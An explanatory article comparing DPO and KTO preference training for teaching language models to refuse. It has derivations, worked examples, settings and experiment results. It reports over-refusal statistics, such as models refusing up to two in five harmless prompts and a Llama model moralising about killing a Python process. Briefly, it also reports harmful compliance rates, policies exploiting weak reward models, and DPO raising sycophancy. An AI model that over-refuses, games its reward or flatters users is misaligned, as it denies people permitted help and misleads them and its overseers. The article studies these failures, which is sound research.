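# Good-or-bad labels versus ranked pairs for teaching language models to refuse

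## What does it take to teach a model to refuse, and how do ranked pairs do it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then turn it into an assistant by training it on much smaller sets of chosen examples, a phase known as post-training. Refusal, meaning that the model declines a request, comes mostly from post-training. The text used in the first phase contains threatening letters as well as polite ones, and next-token prediction favours a convincing continuation of either.

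Developers can teach refusal from two kinds of judgement. They can rank two responses to the same prompt, such as a refusal above a compliant answer, to make a preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for training on these pairs, usually called DPO. Developers can also label a single response as desirable or undesirable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for these binary labels.

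### Refusing well takes two measurements

Suppose one user asks for a letter that threatens a neighbour with violence, and another asks for a firm letter to a neighbour about noise at night. The requests share most of their words and much of their tone, but a model should refuse the first and write the second. Writing the threat is harmful compliance, and refusing to write the noise complaint is a false refusal, which many papers call over-refusal.

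The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A program that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so the refusal rate means little without the false refusal rate.

A response to a harmful request can also be harmless without being a refusal. A model asked for the threatening letter, for example, might write a calm one that proposes a meeting. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which trains a Gemma model with DPO, reports refusals on harmless and toxic prompts separately. It cautions that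 the figure for toxic prompts measures refusal, not the safety of what the model writes.

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. One of their four benchmarks, OR-Bench, has 80,359 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, along with 655 toxic prompts. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the responses. A few of the results:

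| Model | False refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and still gives harmful answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both measures, so reducing one failure need not increase the other. The correlation between the two rates across the 21 models was −0.032, but that near-zero figure depends on Airavata. Without it, Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench numbers give a correlation of about −0.4, a modest tendency for models that refuse more harmless prompts to comply less with harmful ones. Their conclusion that one rate carries essentially no information about the other is therefore a little too strong. Even without Airavata, though, either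 rate accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other, so anyone judging a training method needs both.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but 4.22% of those in XSTest, a smaller benchmark that matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar wording. One XSTest prompt is "How do I kill a Python process?", and an older Llama model responded to it by warning against harming living beings.

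The choice of judge matters even more, at least for harmful compliance. When Al Hasan and Biswas had a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judge the same responses, the two judges' false refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. A tenfold gap could easily exceed the difference between two training methods. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements by hand and reported agreeing with the first judge on 47 and with the second on 41. Those counts cannot both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so the check does little to show which judge to trust.

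Most of the audited models are now old, but newer ones vary in much the same way. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated harmful prompts into dozens of languages and made harmless versions by replacing the dangerous terms with innocent ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated prompts and refused 31.8% of the harmless versions. Qwen3.5-27B also gave harmful answers to 0.4%, but refused only 3.5% of the harmless versions. Safety experts who read the prompts agreed with just 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of those refusals may have been sensible. Label errors don't explain the gap between the two models as easily, because both received the same prompts.

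### Supervised fine-tuning, and what comes after it

Most teams begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The usual name for the model in training is the policy. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the policy assigns to response y after prompt x, with θ standing for its adjustable parameters. SFT minimises

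$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the training examples. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns it into a sum, and training pushes up every token of the good response.

To teach refusal this way, a developer trains the model to answer the request for a threatening letter with a refusal. The letter itself is not part of the loss. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, and some of the probability the refusal gains may come from other good refusals instead.

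Including bad responses in training can improve a model. In a test described in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the developers took a model that had already been through SFT and fine-tuned it further on only the preferred responses from a set of preference pairs. Scores fell on every evaluation task, but they rose when the developers instead used DPO on the same data, with the worse responses included. The test measured general abilities such as mathematics, so it doesn't show that the gain extends to refusal.

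The stages that follow SFT have changed a lot since DPO appeared. Open recipes of 2024 ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from June 2026, Timbers describes DPO disappearing from the leading recipes after DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, with human preferences moving into the reward signal for RL. NVIDIA's reports fit that account. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes SFT on a mixture that includes safety data, RL with automatic checkers and reward models, and, for the larger model, distillation from several specialist models, with no DPO or KTO stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a problem with graders, which is that larger policies increasingly exploit the weaknesses of smaller reward models.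 Some simpler pipelines still use DPO. Olmo 3 kept it, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a DPO-style stage straight after SFT. Nathan Lambert, who hosts Interconnects and used to work on Ai2's recipes, expects DPO to keep working for teams that are starting a recipe and want easy gains. KTO appears in none of these pipelines and is used mainly in research. *LASA* (2026) adapts its loss for safety training, and *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) compares it with SFT and DPO.

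### The log-ratio

DPO and KTO both need a fixed point of comparison. Before training starts, the developer makes a frozen copy of the policy, usually just after SFT, and this copy is the reference model, π_ref. The policy then changes while the reference model stays put. The log of the ratio between their two probabilities, which equals the difference between the logs, gives a score for any response:

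$$\text{log-ratio} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A log-ratio of +2 means that the policy is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the reference model to give the response. At −3, it is about one twentieth as likely. The log-ratio doesn't measure how likely a response is in absolute terms, so a refusal with very odd wording can have a log-ratio of +2 and still almost never appear.

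The log-ratio, averaged over responses that the policy itself produces, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the reference model. Both methods also treat the log-ratio, up to a scale factor, as the response's reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive this result for DPO.

### From a ranked pair to a loss

The derivation starts with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

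$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here y_w is the preferred response (the winner) and y_l is the other one (the loser). If their rewards are equal, the chance that y_w is preferred is 50%. If the reward for y_w is higher by 2, the chance rises to about 88%.

Before DPO, the usual procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used RL to search for the policy that maximises

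$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term favours responses with high reward. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, and the number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO:

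$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with high reward. Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. Computing it requires summing over every possible response to the prompt, which takes far too much computation, so for a long time the formula had little practical use.

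Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. They took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability of the human judgement, expressed in quantities that two language models can supply. Write r̂_w for β times the log-ratio of the preferred response, and r̂_l for β times the log-ratio of the other one. Training makes the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

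$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

This removes the separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate text during training. The developer needs a file of ranked pairs and enough memory for two models.

The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, shows what the loss does to the policy. In the same notation, it is

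$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_l - \hat r_w\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other response down. The factor in front, σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), sets how strong the push is. It is near one when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, exactly one half at the start of training, and close to zero once the ranking is correct by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

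The two pushes act on whole responses. If the preferred refusal is also shorter or more formal than the rejected letter, training strengthens those traits along with the refusal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example outside safety. In half of the preference pairs it describes for Olmo 3, the preferred response came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. After the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before.

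The wording of refusals can cause a similar problem. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources of preferred responses for a small Chinese and English model. Refusals written by people were improbable under the SFT model, and DPO on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. Prompting the SFT model to write its own refusals worked better. The report gives no refusal rates for either method, so the size of the effect is unclear, but the explanation fits the DPO loss because a refusal in the model's own style differs from the rejected answer in fewer incidental ways.

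### The two letters under DPO

When the request is for a threatening letter, the refusal is the preferred response (y_w) and the letter is the rejected one (y_l). For the noise complaint, the letter is preferred. A developer who wants the model to tell the two requests apart would train on both pairs.

Suppose that, partway through training, the refusal of the threatening request has a log-ratio of +2 and the threatening letter has one of −3, a gap of 5. With β at 0.1, a common setting and the one in the Index report, the quantity inside σ is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. At the start, when both log-ratios were zero, the loss was log 2, or about 0.693. The weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.38, so the pair still has most of its original influence. With β this small, the weight gets close to zero only when the gap is very wide, and at a gap of 50 it is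 still about 0.007. With β at 0.5, the weight would fall to that level at a gap of 10, which is how a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Now let both responses become far less likely than they were, with log-ratios of −10 and −15.

| State of the policy | Refusal | Threatening letter | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Refusal up, letter down | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
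| Both far down | −10 | −15 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Ranking reversed | −3 | +2 | −5 | 0.974 |

The second and third rows have the same loss, 0.474. In the second row, the refusal is about seven times as likely as under the reference model, and in the third it is about 22,000 times less likely. The probability that both responses lost in the third row has to go to other responses. Those could be refusals in different words, which would be fine, or threatening letters with different opening lines. The loss on this pair would be the same in either case.

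The cause is the same cancellation that made DPO practical. Anything added equally to both rewards drops out of their difference, whether it is the β log Z(x) term or a shared fall of 12 nats. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every possible response to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, but their result does not cover a shift in only two responses. If the policy's log-ratios for two responses fall by 12 nats, some others must rise, because its probabilities must add up to one. With only one pair for a prompt, the data do not rank those other responses, so the loss does not determine which of them gain.

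In practice, the preferred response sometimes loses probability during training on pairs, which researchers call likelihood displacement. KTO compares each response with a baseline rather than with the other response in a pair, so for a given baseline, a refusal at +2 and a refusal at −10 have different losses.

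## How does KTO learn from one response marked good or bad?

Each KTO training record contains a prompt, one response and a label, which is true for desirable responses and false for undesirable ones. A developer would label the refusal to write the threatening letter true and the letter itself false, in two separate records. KTO doesn't require both, so the file could contain only the refusal. During training, KTO compares each response's log-ratio with a single number, the reference point z0. It pushes the log-ratios of desirable responses above z0 and those of undesirable responses below it.

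KTO grew out of a baseline that worked surprisingly well. Ethayarajh and colleagues had tried a simplified version of PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on a fixed set of responses. Instead of using a reward model, they gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one a reward of −1. This worked as well as DPO on six of seven models, but it was sensitive to its settings and fell clearly behind on the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters. The results suggested that a simple good-or-bad signal could be enough with the right loss function, and they took the shape of KTO's loss from behavioural economics.

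### The parts taken from prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people choose between risky options. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) illustrates it with a gamble that has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less than $60 in cash.

The theory explains this with a value function, which converts an outcome z into the value that a person feels. The value depends on a reference point z0, often whatever the person already has: outcomes above it count as gains and outcomes below it as losses. If d is the distance between z and z0, then

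$$v_{\text{gain}} = d^{\,\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha}$$

The exponent α is usually below 1, so each further dollar matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). The factor λ is usually above 1, so a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With those values, gaining $200 feels only about 1.84 times as good as gaining $100, and losing $100 weighs 2.25 times as much as gaining $100. The gamble then feels about as good as $30 in cash.

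KTO keeps the structure but measures outcomes in nats instead of dollars, so z becomes the log-ratio of a response. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function σ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic function still has diminishing sensitivity, since its curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. They also split λ into two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones.

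KTO mostly drops the loss aversion in prospect theory. Both weights are 1 by default, so bad responses count no more than good ones. The weights also depend on the response's label, whereas λ in the original theory depends on whether the outcome is above or below the reference point. A refusal labeled good with a log-ratio below z0 would be a loss under the theory, but KTO still gives it λ_D, the weight for good responses. The KTO paper suggests a scheme closer to the theory as future work.

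Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which captures people's tendency to overestimate the chance of rare outcomes. KTO leaves it out on the grounds that people never see the full range of responses a model could give. Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on KTO, later restored a version of it.

The psychology is better seen as the source of the idea than as support for it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the value function for monetary gambles "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. They also prove that DPO belongs to the same family as KTO, which they call human-aware losses. DPO uses the rejected response as its reference point, whereas KTO needs no rejected response because it gets its reference point from the policy's general behaviour.

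### The loss, term by term

Write r_θ for the log-ratio of a response, without the factor β that DPO's r̂ includes. KTO assigns the response a value v(x,y), which depends on its label,

$$v_{\text{desirable}} = \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta - z_0)\big), \qquad v_{\text{undesirable}} = \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

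where λ_y stands for λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label.

The difference r_θ − z0 measures how far the response lies above the reference point. For an undesirable response the order is reversed, so its value rises as its log-ratio falls. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting the value from λ_y only keeps the loss from going negative and doesn't affect what the policy learns. With both weights at 1, a response at the reference point has a loss of 0.5, and no response can have a loss above 1, whereas the DPO loss has no upper limit.

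The number β sets how quickly σ flattens. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, much as it does in DPO. In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty in RLHF, whereas KTO's designers added it by hand as a measure of risk aversion.

In theory, the reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$$

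The divergence starts at zero and can never be negative. Because the responses y′ are the policy's own, a desirable refusal counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds that of the policy's typical response. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this discourages blunt changes, because if the policy makes a good response more likely in a way that shifts all its outputs, z0 rises too and the loss hardly improves.

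A classifier with only two possible outputs makes the argument concrete. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, work out this case for a reference model that gives each output a probability of one half. If the policy gives the desirable output a probability of p, then

$$r_\theta - z_0 = (1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The margin is zero at p = 0.5, rises to about 0.28 at p = 0.78, and then falls back to zero at p = 1, because the log-ratio and the KL divergence both equal log 2 there. If training followed the gradient of this whole expression, it would lower the probability of a desirable output once that probability passed 78%.

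KTO avoids this by treating z0 as a constant at each training step, so the derivative ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this makes training more stable. It also limits their argument about blunt changes, because a rise in z0 increases the loss but the gradient does not directly lower z0. The reference point affects training only by changing how strongly each response is pushed up or down.

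### Estimating the reference point

Measuring the KL divergence properly would require the policy to write new responses throughout training, which is slow. KTO uses a shortcut instead. Training code processes records in small groups called microbatches, and KTO pairs each prompt in the group with the response from the next record. The last prompt gets the first response. With m records in the group, the estimate is

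$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Suppose a microbatch has four records, and the mismatched pairs have these log-ratios:

| Prompt asks for | Response taken from the next record | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A threatening letter | A polite letter about noise | +1.5 |
| A letter about noise | A bread recipe | −0.5 |
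| A bread recipe | A phishing email | −0.5 |
| A phishing email | A refusal to write a threatening letter | +3.5 |

The average is 1, so z0 is 1 for all four records. Had the average been −0.75, the estimate would have been zero.

The estimate uses mismatched responses because people often choose the responses in a training file for being unusually good or bad. On their own prompts, such responses tend to have extreme log-ratios, which would make a poor baseline. The estimate requires an additional pass through the models at each step, and it is biased. Setting negative averages to zero biases it upwards, while a policy that learns to avoid undesirable responses after any prompt can bias it downwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by analogy with people, who also judge a response against whatever examples they have seen recently, but this similarity doesn't make the estimate more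 accurate.

The estimate is also noisy when the microbatch is small. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a public implementation of the method, recommends at least four records per step and warns that a large total batch doesn't help if each step processes only a few. The software logs the estimate during training, so users can watch for sudden spikes in KL divergence, which can be a sign of instability.

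A developer can sometimes skip the estimate and fix z0 at zero to save computation. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this when SFT has already trained the model on the same desirable responses that KTO will use, because the estimate then soon falls close to zero. They consider the estimate necessary if there was no earlier SFT or if it used different data. Hugging Face also offers a related loss with no KL term.

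In safety data, some mismatched pairs still fit together. The last row of the table pairs a request for a phishing email with a refusal to write a threatening letter, and a refusal is a good response to that request. Stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" fit almost any harmful request, so training can rightly raise their log-ratios on other prompts, which also raises z0.

### The two letters under KTO

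This example uses the same log-ratios as the DPO example, with β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and the reference point z0 held at 1. The refusal's log-ratio of +2 is 1 nat above the reference point, so its value is σ(0.1), or about 0.525, and its loss is about 0.475. The threatening letter's log-ratio of −3 is 4 nats below the reference point, where an undesirable response should be, so its value is σ(0.4), or about 0.599, and its loss is about 0.401.

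| State of the policy | Refusal's loss | Letter's loss | KTO total | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (both 0, with z0 also 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| Refusal +2, letter −3 | 0.475 | 0.401 | 0.876 | 0.474 |
| Refusal −10, letter −15 | 0.750 | 0.168 | 0.918 | 0.474 |
| Refusal −3, letter +2 | 0.599 | 0.525 | 1.124 | 0.974 |

When the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 12 nats, the DPO loss stays the same, but the KTO total rises by about 0.04. The refusal's loss rises from 0.475 to 0.750, while the letter's loss drops from 0.401 to 0.168.

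The refusal has become about 160,000 times less likely than it was at +2, but the KTO total has risen by less than 5%, which is a weak signal for such a large change. The signal stays weak however far the two responses fall. With a gap of 5 nats between them, the total is lowest, at about 0.876, when they lie equally far above and below z0, and it approaches 1 as both fall without limit. At this β, a joint fall can therefore never raise the total by more than about 0.12.

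Even this signal depends on z0 not falling along with the two responses. If z0 had also fallen by 12 nats, from 1 to −11, both responses would have the same losses as before, and KTO would be as insensitive to the fall as DPO. The estimate of z0 has a floor at zero, so it cannot become negative even if the policy makes every response in the training file less likely, including the mismatched ones.

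### Why the gradient fades at both extremes

Write z for r_θ − z0. For a single response, the gradient of the KTO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with a minus sign for desirable responses and a plus sign for undesirable ones. Training moves against the gradient, so desirable responses become more likely and undesirable ones less likely. The product σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) sets the strength of the push. It peaks at 0.25 when the response is exactly at the reference point, and it shrinks towards zero in both directions.

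For the desirable refusal, with β at 0.1 and z0 at 1, the strength of the push is as follows:

| Refusal's log-ratio | Strength of the push | Relative to +2 |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.0022 | 0.9% |
| −10 | 0.187 | 75% |
| +2 | 0.249 | 100% |
| +60 | 0.0027 | 1.1% |

At +60 the small push makes sense, because the policy has already learned to favour the refusal. At −60 the policy has moved far from the refusal and needs the most correction, but the push is only about a hundredth as strong as at +2. By contrast, if the refusal were at −60 and the threatening letter at zero, DPO's weight would be 0.998, close to the maximum of 1.

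Small changes per token can add up to a log-ratio of −60, because a response's log-ratio is the sum over its tokens. A 200-token response reaches −60 if its tokens' log-probabilities fall by an average of 0.3 nats. But every response starts at zero, where KTO pushes it hardest, so a desirable refusal can reach −60 only if training on other examples lowers its log-ratio.

This may help when labels are wrong. Suppose most of the training records teach the model to write helpful letters about noise, and one record mistakenly marks a refusal of such a letter as desirable. The other records make the policy less likely to give that refusal, and the mistaken record gradually loses its influence. Correct labels can lose their influence in the same way. If a rare kind of harmful request looks much like ordinary requests for help, the model could stop learning from the refusals that teach it to recognise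 that kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge both the benefit and the risk. They prove that the gradient vanishes at both extremes, and the latest version of their paper adds the condition that the gradient of the response's log-probability must stay bounded. They also prove that KTO has an advantage when labels contradict each other.

They suggest using a lower β and more passes through the data so that fewer examples are neglected. With β at 0.01, a refusal at −60 gets about 91% of the push it would get at +2. Lowering β also makes every push smaller, because β multiplies the whole gradient, which is one reason for the extra passes.

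The fading also explains why a joint fall changes the KTO total for the two letters. DPO always gives the upward push on the preferred response the same weight as the downward push on the rejected one, whereas KTO weights each response separately. With the refusal at −10 and the letter at −15, the refusal gets an upward push of strength 0.187 and the letter a downward push of 0.140. This difference favours the refusal's recovery but doesn't guarantee it, because the pushes act through shared parameters.

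The reference point can also help against indiscriminate refusal. Suppose a policy has drifted towards refusing everything, so that stock refusals have a log-ratio of +30 after any prompt. If they make up two thirds of a microbatch and the other responses have log-ratios of zero, z0 is 20. A refusal of the noise complaint, correctly marked undesirable, then gets a downward push of strength 0.197, compared with 0.045 if z0 were zero. However, KTO can push down false refusals directly only if the training file contains some.

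### Recommended settings

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters more than any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. They suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, against a usual 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Their tuned settings for Llama-3 8B use that higher rate, with β at 0.05 after SFT and 0.10 without SFT. Hugging Face gives somewhat different advice:

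| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, usually no more than 10⁻⁶ when β is 0.1 |
| β | 0.01–0.10 for larger models after SFT; 0.10–1.00 for smaller models without SFT | 0.1 by default |
| Total batch size | 8–128 | 16–128 |
| Records per step | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to about 1.33 |

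The paper's learning rates conflict with Hugging Face's advice. For Llama-3 8B without SFT, the paper's rate is five times the usual maximum that Hugging Face gives for the same β. Hugging Face also advises lowering the rate as β falls, which makes the paper's setting after SFT look even more aggressive. The paper has the better evidence for models like the two it tested, because its figures come from a search over settings, while Hugging Face offers no experiments to support its lower maximum. Anyone comparing KTO with DPO should still tune the rate for each method separately, since a shared rate could easily put one of them at a disadvantage.

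The last row of the table concerns unequal numbers of good and bad examples. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, the paper's rule is

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

A file with 2,000 desirable and 8,000 undesirable responses would need a λ_D between 4 and 6 if λ_U stays at 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best ratio was 4:3 on a mixture of three datasets and 1:1 on another dataset, UltraFeedback.

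The KTO paper notes that preventing toxicity may need the opposite weighting, with the total weight on good responses (λ_D n_D) below the total weight on bad ones (λ_U n_U), because avoiding bad outputs then matters more than producing good ones. The paper does not test this on a safety task, but its general tests suggest that such a weighting can reduce performance. On UltraFeedback, which has equal numbers of good and bad responses, halving λ_D to 0.5 reduced the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Lowering λ_D to 0.75 reduced the score only to 50.6.

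The two weights also give only coarse control over refusal. Raising λ_U increases the weight of every undesirable response, so a false refusal of the noise complaint gains as much weight as the threatening letter. Whether the model becomes more cautious depends on which error is more common in the training data.

### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues released the first version of their paper in February 2024, and the main experiments used models that are now several generations old. None of the experiments measured refusal, on either harmful or harmless requests. In the closest test, GPT-4 compared responses for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together. A model could win that comparison by being more concise, so the results are weak evidence about safety.

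The main test covered seven models from the Pythia and Llama families, with between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters. Contextual AI, where much of the work took place, released 56 models from the project, one for each combination of the seven sizes and eight training methods. The training data combined three public sets of human preferences between pairs of responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues turned these pairs into binary labels by marking every preferred response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They admit that this is naive, since the better of two responses can still be bad.

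GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the responses that SFT would have used as targets. After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT also produced much longer responses, sometimes inventing whole conversations, which KTO did not do. All methods used DPO's default learning rate, which is well below the rate that the paper later recommends for KTO, so the choice of learning rate probably didn't favour KTO.

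The researchers also tested whether KTO was benefiting from paired data. In one test, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses before training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving as few as one desirable response for every ten undesirable ones. They raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still matched or beat DPO. In another, they trained Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 judged the resulting model's responses better than the target responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO with all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test shows that KTO can work without pairs, but it doesn't show that KTO is better than DPO. Human judges did see a clear difference when both methods used the full data, preferring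 KTO's responses to the targets in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1% of another 214.

KTO can also be trained without undesirable responses. Trained only on desirable ones, it averaged 31.1 across six benchmarks at β = 0.1, against 29.7 for SFT, so in that setting it has little advantage over SFT, which is simpler.

The most informative experiments changed one part of the loss at a time. They started from an SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback. GSM8K tests school mathematics, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed baseline model.

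| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
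| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

In the KTO researchers' own tests, KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 5.3 on TydiQA, where it also did worse than SFT alone.

Fixing z0 at zero lowered scores by about four points on each of the two reasoning benchmarks and by almost nothing on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the shape of the curve lowered scores more. The logarithmic version replaces 1 − σ with −log σ, as DPO does, so the push no longer fades when the policy is badly wrong about an example. Scores fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, to about DPO's level. A later method, Binary Classifier Optimization, nevertheless trains on binary labels with a logarithmic loss. The straight-line version removes the fading at both extremes, and performance on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. So most of KTO's advantage on these two benchmarks seems to come from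 giving less weight to extreme examples, with the moving reference point contributing less. Ignoring hard examples should help most when labels are noisy, as UltraFeedback's are, so a carefully checked set of refusals might not benefit in the same way.

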